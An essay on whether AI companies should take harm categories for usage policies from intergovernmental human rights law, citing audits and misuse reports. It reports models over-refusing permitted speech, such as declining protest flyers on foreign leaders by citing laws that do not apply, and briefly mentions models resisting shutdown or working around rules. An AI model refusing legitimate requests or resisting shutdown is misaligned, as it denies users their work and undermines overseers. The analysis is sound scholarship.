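# Should AI safety policies take their harm categories from intergovernmental institutions?

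## Usage policies and intergovernmental harm categories

A usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, is a company's published rules on what people may and may not do with its AI products. It consists mostly of harm categories, which are named classes of harm, such as terrorism, self-harm or fraud, that the company prohibits, restricts or monitors. The policy binds users because the company writes it into its terms of service or, for downloadable models, into the licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Klyman writes, "Developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use."

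States had defined many of the same harms long before AI companies wrote usage policies. Treaties define genocide and torture, the World Health Organization (WHO) classifies self-harm, and the UN Security Council keeps a list of terrorist groups. These all come from intergovernmental institutions, bodies that states create and run. Whether AI companies should take their categories from such bodies or keep writing their own depends a good deal on what the companies need the categories for.

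### From the policy to the user's account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a pamphlet arguing that a town's religious minority is a threat and that other residents should drive it out.

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, prohibits inciting or promoting "hateful behavior" and promoting discrimination on the basis of religion. A separate clause covers conspiratorial narratives aimed at a group. The policy does not define hateful behaviour. The category is a term in a contract at this stage. Users can learn from it what the company may punish, but it does not yet change what the model will write.

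Companies write a model specification to state how they want the model itself to behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document describes the model, not the whole product, and that separate usage policies cover the product's users. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow such documents, contrasts Anthropic's stress on traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness with OpenAI's detailed behavioural guidelines.

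OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule against hateful content about protected groups, including religious ones. The rule is at "root" level, so neither users nor businesses building on the model can switch it off. In one example, a user asks for all the reasons to put Christians into camps, and in the approved answer the model declines and offers the history of religious persecution instead. A separate root-level rule forbids content that praises or aids violent extremism. Under this rule, the model refuses to write a recruiting pamphlet for ISIS but explains how such pamphlets work. It can also give an example of extremist propaganda to a user who wants to learn why such material does harm, as long as it labels and criticises the example.

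The category has therefore changed between the two documents. Anthropic's clause concerns what the user is doing, while OpenAI's rule depends on whether the text endorses the hatred. OpenAI has since revised its document more than once. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the 29 October 2026 version as built around five values, including harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with an earlier one and found no change in the red lines, the short list of uses that OpenAI rules out in every deployment.

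A written rule affects the model only once the company trains on it. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes removing some policy-breaking material from the training data and then training the model to refuse certain requests. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. In the pamphlet example, a rater would prefer an answer that declines and offers some history to one that supplies the text. A language model can also rate answers against a written standard, and is then called an auto-rater. *SpecEval* used such models to test whether other models kept to their specifications. The policy also supplies the standard for identifying unhelpful refusals. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for these, it counted the cases in which the model mistook a harmless prompt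 for a breach of the policy.

Training of this sort gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, but it doesn't always do so. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from its specification: training lags behind revisions, it sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. This matters for proposals to import treaty definitions, because a definition with four or five conditions must be turned into examples that raters label the same way, and some of the conditions may be lost in the process.

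Because trained refusals sometimes fail, companies add classifiers, programs that sort requests or outputs into categories. A classifier typically returns a score, and the company has to choose the score that triggers a response. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes an OpenAI classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Approved organisations receive scores that help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, but the reviewers make the decision. Anthropic's policy mentions real-time safeguards that may block an output, and adds that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules. The choice of threshold matters as much as the wording of the category. A threshold low enough to stop the pamphlet would probably also stop a historian's essay on similar pamphlets, while a high one would let politer versions of the pamphlet through.

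The last step is action against the user's account. Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit access, or suspend or close the account. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it can't be used to count bans for hateful content or any other single harm. Klyman reports that in 2023 only two of ten leading developers gave users any justification when enforcing a policy against them. Enforcement teams' findings also inform the policy itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists spotting new kinds of misuse among the team's tasks, and the company says it revises the policy as it learns of risks it had not foreseen.

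### Who writes the international categories, and whom they bind

The phrase "international standards" covers documents of very different kinds.

| Kind of source | Example | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | Genocide Convention (1948) | States, by negotiation | The states that join it |
| Soft law | UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) | States, by negotiation | Nobody, in law |
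| Agency classification | WHO's International Classification of Diseases | Specialists draft it and member states adopt it | Member states, when they compile health statistics |
| Sanctions list | The Security Council's list of people and groups tied to ISIL (ISIS) and Al-Qaida | A committee of the Council's fifteen members | All UN member states |
| Expert panel | General comments of the UN Human Rights Committee | Eighteen experts whom the treaty's member states elect | Nobody, in law, though courts and governments give them weight |

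None of these binds an AI company directly. A treaty or sanctions list binds a company once a state turns it into national law. Sanctions lists oblige governments to freeze the assets of the people on them and to stop those people travelling.

Each source also reflects the purpose it was created for. The International Classification of Diseases exists so that health ministries count deaths and illnesses in the same way. Its current revision, ICD-11, separates suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and self-injury without suicidal intent, a finer division than most usage policies make, but it contains no rule about what anyone may write on those subjects. The Security Council's committee can list a group without a general definition of terrorism because the test is association with ISIL or Al-Qaida. Expert panels also serve different purposes. The Human Rights Committee interprets one treaty,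 whereas the forty-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 assesses evidence about the technology.

The European Union belongs in a separate class because the states that created it also gave it power to make law. The Council, where member governments sit, and a directly elected Parliament pass regulations that apply to companies without action by national parliaments, and the European Commission can fine companies that break some of them. Anthropic published its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) under one such regulation. Another, the EU's AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. Klyman points out that this requirement leaves the contents of the policy to the company, and contrasts it with Chinese guidance from February 2024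 that specifies 31 risks developers must guard against. The arguments for and against borrowing are needed only when a company chooses to borrow, as when it takes a definition from the WHO, and not when it is obeying EU or Chinese law.

### Articles 19 and 20(2), and how they reach a company

For speech, and so for much of what a language model produces, the central treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and more than 170 states have joined. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds. Its third paragraph lets a state limit that freedom only on conditions, which together make up the Article 19 test:

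- The limit must be set out in law. The Human Rights Committee, in its General Comment No. 34 of 2011, reads this to mean a law clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and one that does not leave officials to decide as they please.
- It must serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim. The Committee takes necessity to include proportionality, so a state should use the least intrusive measure that would do the job.

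Article 19 sets out when a state may restrict speech, whereas Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Speech must both advocate hatred and amount to incitement to fall under this ban. A pamphlet that merely mocks a religious minority might count as advocacy of hatred without inciting anyone, while one urging neighbours to drive the minority out comes much closer to incitement. Article 20(2) also covers fewer grounds than company policies usually do, omitting sex, sexual orientation and disability. In the Committee's view, a ban under Article 20 must still pass the Article 19 test. The United States, home to 19 of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample, joined the covenant with a reservation to Article 20 that protects its own constitutional law on speech.

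Both articles place obligations on states. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Harvard scholar John Ruggie drafted for the UN and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, connect them to companies. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by business, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. Both must give victims access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility covers at least the rights in the ICCPR, including those in Article 19, even though companies are not parties to the covenant. In practice, a company should make a public commitment to respect human rights, find out which rights its business could harm, act on the findings, track and report the results, and help put right the damage it causes or contributes to. The Principles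 are soft law, so no court can enforce them against an AI company unless a legislature has written similar requirements into statute.

### What a company can borrow

"Adopting UN definitions" can mean at least five different things, and a company can do any one of them without the rest.

- A label is the bare word: OpenAI's red lines name genocide, torture and forced labour, all of them treaty terms, without attaching the treaties' definitions.
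- A definition fixes what the word covers: a policy could define a child as the Convention on the Rights of the Child does, as anyone under 18 unless national law sets adulthood earlier.
- A list names particular people, groups or substances: a company could bar praise for every organisation on the Security Council's ISIL and Al-Qaida list.
- A test is a set of questions to put to each case: before banning a kind of political pamphlet, a company could ask whether the ban is clear, serves a listed aim and goes no further than it must.
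- A procedure lays down who has to do what, and when: a company could consult religious minorities before it rewrites its hate rule, and give users whose accounts it closes a way to appeal.

A borrowed category is a harm category that takes its label, definition, list or test from an intergovernmental source. A procedure is a way of making and applying categories, and it works equally well for categories a company wrote itself.

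Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between borrowing a term, a definition and a procedure. A company that prohibits "genocide" may get credit for following international law when it has adopted only the word and still decides for itself what the word means. The Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, and a content reviewer who doesn't know this will use the word more loosely. The reverse mistake is also common. Someone may reasonably object that Article 20(2) is too narrow to serve as a hate-speech rule for a chatbot, but this is an argument against one definition and doesn't weaken the case for an appeals procedure. Companies also borrow definitions without acknowledging the source, and alter them. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", which is the definition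 in the Convention on the Rights of the Child without its exception for national law, and the policy does not mention the convention.

There are three main positions. The first is that companies should base their policies on international human rights standards, including their tests and procedures, because states across the world have already agreed to them, which is not true of any company's own rules. The second is that companies should write their own categories, because they can see how people misuse their models and must make the rules work at scale. The third is that companies should borrow international categories that are precise and widely accepted, write their own elsewhere, and press intergovernmental institutions to define the harms that neither companies nor institutions have yet defined well.

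## The case for adopting international human rights standards

The argument for human rights standards began with social media. In 2018 the law professor David Kaye was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. That year he reported to the Council on how platforms such as Facebook and YouTube decide what their users may post. He found that the companies governed the speech of billions of people under rules that were often vague and enforced with little explanation. Kaye recommended that they write the principles of human rights law into their terms of service and hold their restrictions to the test that Article 19 sets for states. He accepted that the UN Guiding Principles do not bind companies. But he saw a strong case for adopting them because of the companies' "overwhelming role in public life globally", as quoted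 in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, an article in a Yale law journal.

### A vocabulary that no company owns

People who now make this argument about AI companies start from the law's origins. States negotiated the ICCPR over many years, and no AI company helped draft it. According to *But Facebook's Not a Country*, no other source of rules on speech is as widely known or as formally adopted. This makes it a natural fallback where societies disagree. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that techniques for controlling models can also serve censors. It concedes that countries draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places, but it treats any application of these techniques that violates internationally recognised human rights as misuse.

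The First Amendment to the US constitution is the obvious alternative to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, since most large AI developers are American. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, considers the First Amendment the stronger protection but still prefers the covenant as a benchmark. Many democracies outlaw some of the speech that the First Amendment protects, so it would be a poor standard for a product used worldwide.

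The covenant also leaves companies a good deal of room to set their own rules. It obliges states to ban only two kinds of speech, propaganda for war and incitement to hatred, and otherwise sets conditions that any ban has to meet. A homework tutor for children and a writing assistant for novelists could have very different rules that both meet those conditions. Supporters therefore want companies to borrow mainly a test and a set of procedures, and only occasionally a definition.

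A company that adopts the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which took effect in 1976, can draw on about fifty years of interpretation. The Human Rights Committee has decided, for example, that a state may not generally prohibit mistaken opinions or wrong accounts of past events, and that laws punishing criticism of the government are incompatible with the covenant. For hate speech, the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted at a UN meeting in Morocco in 2012, lists six things to weigh before treating speech as criminal incitement: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form, how far the speech spreads, and how likely and imminent the harm is. A company writing its own hate speech rule would have to work out for itself, for example, that the speaker's status affects how dangerous the speech is. Intergovernmental bodies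 also continue to issue new interpretation. In December 2025, a Council of Europe committee adopted a *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* for freedom of expression.

*United Nations Free Speech Standards as the Global Benchmark* (2021) quotes experts who see UN standards moving towards more protection for speech, but it also urges free-speech advocates to promote the more protective provisions over the less protective ones. A company that adopts the standards would also take on this dispute over which provisions should take priority.

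Supporters see a further advantage over the usual practice of training models on raters' preferences, since raters may well want a model to refuse to argue an unpopular minority's case. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which proposes testing models on human rights law, contrasts such preferences with treaties and the official comments on them, whose meaning does not depend on what any population prefers. This independence matters a great deal for a right that exists largely to protect unpopular people.

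### Disinformation under the Article 19 test

The most direct argument that AI companies should adopt these standards is Calvet-Bademunt's *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026), a position paper on disinformation for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Calvet-Bademunt, a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, treats usage policies as private regulation of speech because they affect what users can seek, receive and pass on. He turns the three parts of the Article 19 test into criteria that a machine learning team could check while drafting a rule, and applies them to the public policies of eight leading providers as they stood on 21 January 2026.

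Calvet-Bademunt found three recurring faults, each corresponding to one part of the test. The prohibitions were too vague to meet the requirement of clarity. They seldom specified how the false information was supposed to cause harm, so nobody can tell which legitimate aim they serve. The providers also said little about milder measures they might have used, so a reader cannot judge whether the bans were necessary.

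An earlier audit shows how criteria of this kind work on particular companies. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues at The Future of Free Speech collected the terms and usage policies of eight developers in May and June 2025 and put these questions to each rule on disinformation:

- Does the policy define disinformation?
- Does it name the harm that justifies the restriction, such as damage to public health?
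- Does it state an aim that Article 19 recognises?
- Has the company said publicly how it weighed other measures, chose the least intrusive one and checked that it works?

No company passed all four. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek gave at least a broad definition, while OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba banned disinformation or misinformation without defining it. None named a harm or aim that covered its whole rule, although several mentioned health or elections in connection with part of it. xAI's only rule on the subject asked users not to mislead people, for instance about where an output came from.

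Anthropic's definition, the most detailed of the eight, illustrates how the test works. One clause barred "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". Public health is on the closed list of aims in Article 19, so a ban on fake cancer cures could pass. Science is not on the list. A false claim about the age of a fossil hurts nobody's health or reputation, so a lawyer applying the test would strike the reference to science or ask what harm it is meant to prevent. The clause could be fixed in a few minutes, and users would then know more about what the company punishes.

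The necessity question is harder for a company to answer, because a chatbot has options other than refusing. The Future of Free Speech's *A framework of first reference* (2021), written for social media platforms, would reserve the most intrusive restrictions for disinformation that promotes real and immediate harm. A fake notice giving the wrong polling day would qualify, but a social media post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory probably would not. A model could write that post and add the evidence against its claim.

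The audit was lenient on necessity, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all passed because of documents other than their policies, mostly reports on how often their models refuse. Meta's evidence included a fall in Llama's refusals on debated political and social topics, from 7% to below 2%. That fall does not show that Meta compared a ban on disinformation with anything milder. Under stricter marking, all seven companies that had a rule would have failed.

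It is also not always clear which policies contain a disinformation rule. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared providers' terms and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google specifically barred the spread of misinformation. The comparison included DeepSeek, for which the audit had found both a rule and a definition. The results may differ partly because the audit counted any ban on using the product to mislead. Even with checkable criteria, someone must decide what to check, and some critics think the tests are too indeterminate to settle much even after that decision.

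### What models refuse to write

Human rights law appeals to free-speech advocates because, unlike most safety frameworks, it treats an unjustified refusal as a wrong in itself. A company that measures only harmful outputs can always improve its figures by refusing more requests. Article 19 requires reasons for those refusals as well.

The Future of Free Speech first looked for such refusals in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, published in February 2024. It gave chatbots prompts for what it called "soft" hate speech, which may hurt members of a group but which international law does not recognise as incitement. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. The chatbots were also generally willing to argue one side of a question but not the other, though the organisation described its evidence for this as anecdotal.

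For the 2025 audit, the researchers wrote 64 prompts on live controversies, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and whether Russia or Ukraine was responsible for the war. They asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting a view in the other 40. They gave every prompt to each of the eight models once, in English, between 26 August and 10 September 2025. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. They also scored each company on 27 questions about its policies, training, openness and treatment of users, with the prompt results making up 16 of the 66 possible points. The table shows The Future of Free Speech's results.

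| Company and model | Defined disinformation in its policy | Arguments supplied | Facebook posts written | All prompts answered | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | No rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 100% | 58% | 73% | 59% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | 100% | 93% | 95% | 58% |
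| Mistral, Medium 3.1 | Yes | 100% | 93% | 95% | 46% |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 | Yes | 79% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | No | 75% | 40% | 53% | 22% |

Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and they did so only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the status of Taiwan. The other models refused only when the researchers asked for a post.

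These figures give little support to the idea that better-drafted policies produce more open models. Anthropic had the fullest definition of disinformation, yet Claude wrote fewer posts than any model except Alibaba's, while Llama wrote nearly all of them even though Meta had no definition. Between the two audits, the share of prompts answered rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI, though both audits found the written policies vague. The audits used different sets of prompts, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but clearer policies probably did not cause it. Eight companies are too few to settle the question. The more cautious claim, that clear rules let users know what is allowed and give them a basis for appeal, does not depend on the answer.

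The scoring also favours light restriction. xAI, the one company with no written rules on hate speech or disinformation, earned the highest mark for its terms and policies, 11 points out of 16, and Anthropic came next with 7. The audit measures restriction, which is a proper concern for a free-speech organisation. But human rights law is also meant to protect the people whom speech can hurt, and assessing that protection would require examining what Grok writes when a user asks for incitement.

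### Government demands

The most thorough recent evidence on state influence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is a body of outside experts that applies human rights law when it reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies with requests about the leaders and governments of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers sent every query in English from Australia and repeated each one five times, collecting 13,524 usable responses.

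The models refused 14% of the requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarch, which does not apply to a user in Australia. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders when the leader was Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote the flyer when it was about Donald Trump or King Charles.

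The Oversight Board could not establish what caused this pattern. It may come from censored training data, deliberate restrictions, or a general caution about requests that could land someone in prison. Models that advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country often mentioned the danger to the protester. Whatever the cause, a law that the Human Rights Committee regards as illegitimate ends up limiting what people can write with a model's help in countries that never passed it.

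Company policies do little to prevent this, and one common clause may make it worse. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell their users not to break local law. Where local law forbids insulting the king, that clause makes the ban part of the company's policy, unless the company also recognises a standard that ranks above local law. One such standard is Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised human rights. Social media companies have found ways to do this, such as blocking a post only in the country whose law forbids it. Some also publish counts of government requests, and since 2024 Meta has told users when it removed their content at a government's request. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose such requests at every stage from training onwards,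 and to tell users when a legal restriction or official pressure has shaped an answer.

Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye as Special Rapporteur, argued in 2021 that companies whose rules rest on human rights standards are better able to resist pressure to remove legitimate speech. Such a company can tell a government that the demand breaks a treaty the government has joined, which is harder to dismiss than an appeal to the company's own rules. The argument is weaker against governments that have not joined. Cambodia, Thailand and Turkey are parties to the ICCPR, but China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has neither signed nor ratified it.

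A promise to respect human rights has not been enough by itself. Google, Anthropic and Meta had all publicly committed to these standards, according to The Future of Free Speech, yet the Oversight Board names models from all three among those that were markedly less willing to criticise repressive governments. Voluntary adoption also leaves a company free to change its mind, which was part of Kaye's complaint. The evidence for Anthropic's commitment was Claude's original 2023 constitution, which included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the revised constitution no longer incorporates them.

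### Duties of states and responsibilities of companies

Article 19 was a response to what states can do to people. A state can imprison someone for writing a pamphlet, whereas an AI company can only decline to write it, and the user can try a competitor or write it themselves. It is fair to ask why Article 19's limits on states should also apply to AI companies.

Supporters reply that the Guiding Principles give companies a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not a treaty binds them. In *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, Aswad (2026) argues that the right to seek and receive information covers the outputs of generative AI, and that a person who shares an output as part of their own speech is exercising the right to impart information. Providers of general-purpose services should therefore respect these rights in how they run them.

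Users also may not be able to avoid a refusal by switching products, because many products run on the same few models. A refusal that a developer trains into one model can appear in a chatbot, a search tool and an office assistant. The Oversight Board reads Principle 19 as making the developer responsible for helping to address those effects in its customers' products.

This reply gives a company good reason to find out how its rules affect users' expression, to publish and explain them, and to offer an appeal. It does not show, as some of its supporters want, that every refusal has to pass the Article 19 test as a criminal law would. To apply the test at all, The Future of Free Speech has to accept a detailed public policy in place of a law, and it admits that nobody yet knows how far the standards apply to a private conversation between one person and a chatbot.

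On 5 May 2026 Amnesty International sought to hold two AI companies to this responsibility. It wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military use of their models, and asked for information and a response. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published the correspondence. OpenAI replied on 12 May, arguing that AI will increasingly be used in conflict whatever any one company does, so the question is how to limit the harm and uphold legal and human rights standards. It pointed to its ban on illegal activity, which it said includes war crimes, genocide, torture and mass domestic surveillance. It also said that its agreement with the US Department of War rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and that technical guardrails and embedded staff would support these limits.

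The letter mentions human rights repeatedly but refers to neither the Guiding Principles nor any treaty, and it does not describe an assessment of how military use might affect anyone's rights. An international standard might have changed OpenAI's red line, which covers only "domestic" surveillance. In 2014 the Human Rights Committee told the United States that its surveillance had to respect the covenant's right to privacy both at home and abroad. The US government has long disputed that the covenant applies outside its territory. OpenAI's red line follows this narrower view, and the letter does not explain why.

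Companies may also hesitate to adopt human rights standards because some effects on human rights come from their own conduct. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement*, a guide for firms that work with generative AI, recommends that policies address effects on all human rights. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) applies the right to privacy to training data and concludes that chatbots and image generators that depend on unlawful web scraping are incompatible with human rights law. Amnesty wants governments to prohibit them. A developer that adopts Article 19 but leaves out the right to privacy is choosing for itself which international standards to adopt.

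### Weapons, self-harm and cyberattack

The Article 19 test is almost ideally suited to disinformation. Falsehood alone is not a ground for restricting speech, so to justify a rule, a company must show which falsehoods harm whom, and most companies have not tried. The argument for using the test matters less for other kinds of content. The audits offer no guidance on illegal content or existential risks, because the 2025 prompts deliberately excluded both.

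Instructions for making a nerve agent are information, so Article 19 covers them, but a ban easily meets its test for restrictions. The ban protects lives and national security, a company can word it clearly, and a warning label would not give the same protection. It is still worth asking whether a refusal is necessary, since it prevents little if the same facts are in a school textbook. Chemists who know what the model adds have to answer that question without help from General Comment No. 34.

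Self-harm fits the closed list of aims less neatly, because protecting "the rights of others" does not cover what users may do to themselves. Protecting public health does cover it, and children have their own treaty. Proportionality is more useful, because it favours a model that keeps talking to a user who mentions suicide, while withholding the methods, over one that ends the conversation at the word.

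How well the Article 19 test fits cyberattacks depends on what the model is doing. A user who asks how a software flaw works is seeking information. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network on a user's instructions, hardly any of this is expression, and the rights at stake are the patients' rights to privacy, health and life. Google has experimented with a taxonomy of harms based on human rights as a whole, which could cover such cases. The part of the Article 19 test that carries over to all three categories is mostly its procedure of publishing the rule, giving the reason for it and hearing appeals.

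A proportionality test would be a mistake for some harms. International law permits no balancing for slavery or torture, so a policy that applied the test to requests for help with torture would misread the law. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models against the Universal Declaration, found that models tend to make this error. It attributes the error to training from human feedback, which rewards answers that weigh one consideration against another, even on the few subjects where that is wrong. It recommends that developers mark the difference in their training data, with examples of rights that nothing can outweigh.

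## The case for categories written by the companies

Human rights law has least to offer on weapons and cyberattacks. On both subjects, AI companies have information that few others do, because they can often see what people ask their models to do. They can also revise their rules quickly and write them in enough detail to train a model on, and they may have to answer in court if the rules fail. The companies make this case piecemeal, in notices of policy changes and reports on misuse.

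### What the companies can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods with both civilian and military uses. Nearly every request was ordinary, such as a price quote, a tender document or a search for suppliers. But the account also contained briefings to the manager's director that described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. Recognizing the scheme required access to the whole account, which diplomats drafting an intergovernmental definition would not have.

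Misuse also takes forms that existing rules may not cover. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. Claude helped build the software but did not analyse the files that the software produced on individuals. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited tracking people without their consent, but did not mention building surveillance systems for others to use. The version in force since November 2026 prohibits both. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced the revision, lists surveillance among the kinds of misuse that informed it.

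But companies do not always see misuse first. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a firm called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had documented an S2T surveillance product in February 2023. Anthropic also acknowledges that the public evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons had come from academics, governments, international organisations and journalists, while AI companies had published nothing. Some customers can also hide what they are doing. A platform serving virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude used the model through a service that kept no data.

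The companies' advantage is clearest for methods of misuse that depend on the models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malware, and rewrite the malware until the products no longer could. The company whose model did the rewriting was well placed to notice this.

### Rules precise enough to train on

A rule for a model also has to work as an instruction. OpenAI wants its Model Spec to be precise enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can clearly tell whether the answer follows the spec. It therefore includes example answers to hard, borderline prompts.

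In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides the plan, and an answer that first asks the user to justify the business ethically breaks the rule. The WHO's tobacco treaty, which has more than 180 parties, commits governments to measures such as taxes and limits on advertising. It is clear that tobacco is harmful, but it doesn't address whether a chatbot should help with the plan. An AI company that borrowed the WHO's category would still have to decide that itself.

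The tobacco example also illustrates why OpenAI avoids judging morality broadly. OpenAI argues that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. Its models instead follow a ranked set of instructions within a fairly small number of hard limits, mostly on catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. OpenAI adds limits that could restrict intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary. Letting a company write categories in this way is less presumptuous than it first sounds, because most moral questions are left to the user.

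Choosing the hard limits is still a moral judgement. OpenAI concedes that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves values, and that a more intelligent model would not settle the question. Its condition that a limit be necessary also resembles part of the Article 19 test, but only the company judges whether a limit meets it. OpenAI replies that it publishes the rules so that outsiders can criticise them, and that it has made many changes in response. Its own staff still give final approval.

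OpenAI usually aims to keep its Model Spec between zero and three months ahead of how its models behave. Rules written further ahead would describe behaviour that nobody has yet trained, but an outdated document may not cover a new ability. An intergovernmental institution seems unlikely to keep to that schedule for each company's models.

For some harms, companies can find few categories to borrow from intergovernmental institutions. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on 14 September 2026, sets limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's own models. The 37-page document focuses on human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept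 shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The main treaties on speech, weapons and crime have no category for models that resist shutdown or evade rules, because their drafters had the actions of people and states in mind. A developer can test its models for this behaviour.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at publication, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is good evidence that companies can name harms that states have not, but it does not yet show that the resulting rules work.

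### Anthropic's revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so readers can compare them. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) counts five versions: one from September 2023, two from June 2024, one from September 2025 and the current one from November 2026. Anthropic's explanations for the changes have become more specific over time.

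Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* briefly explained the 2024 revision, announcing it alongside an iPhone app and a subscription for business teams. It mentioned no case of misuse. The company had set apart some "high-risk" uses that needed extra safeguards, and now required organisations to tell people when they were dealing with an AI.

Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic gave two reasons for its next revision, in August 2025. Models that could operate computers and carry out long tasks had created new risks, which called for new rules on cyberattacks. Users had also complained that the political rules were so broad that they hindered legitimate research and writing. The June 2024 policy had prohibited even promoting a position on a political issue. Anthropic replaced this blanket ban with narrower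 rules against deception and disruption.

Anthropic relied more openly on observed misuse in its notice of 8 October 2026. It had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The policy already prohibited this in separate clauses on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic combined them in a new section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial.

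One case in the September report shows why it was sensible to organise a category around method. Someone in Kenya used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 posts made to look like spontaneous praise for the energy minister, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. An elections rule would have covered only the posts about the minister. A category organised around the method covers both, and Anthropic could see the method because it had both sets of requests.

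The November revision also added requirements for equipment that Claude controls without human approval, such as vehicles and industrial machinery. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.

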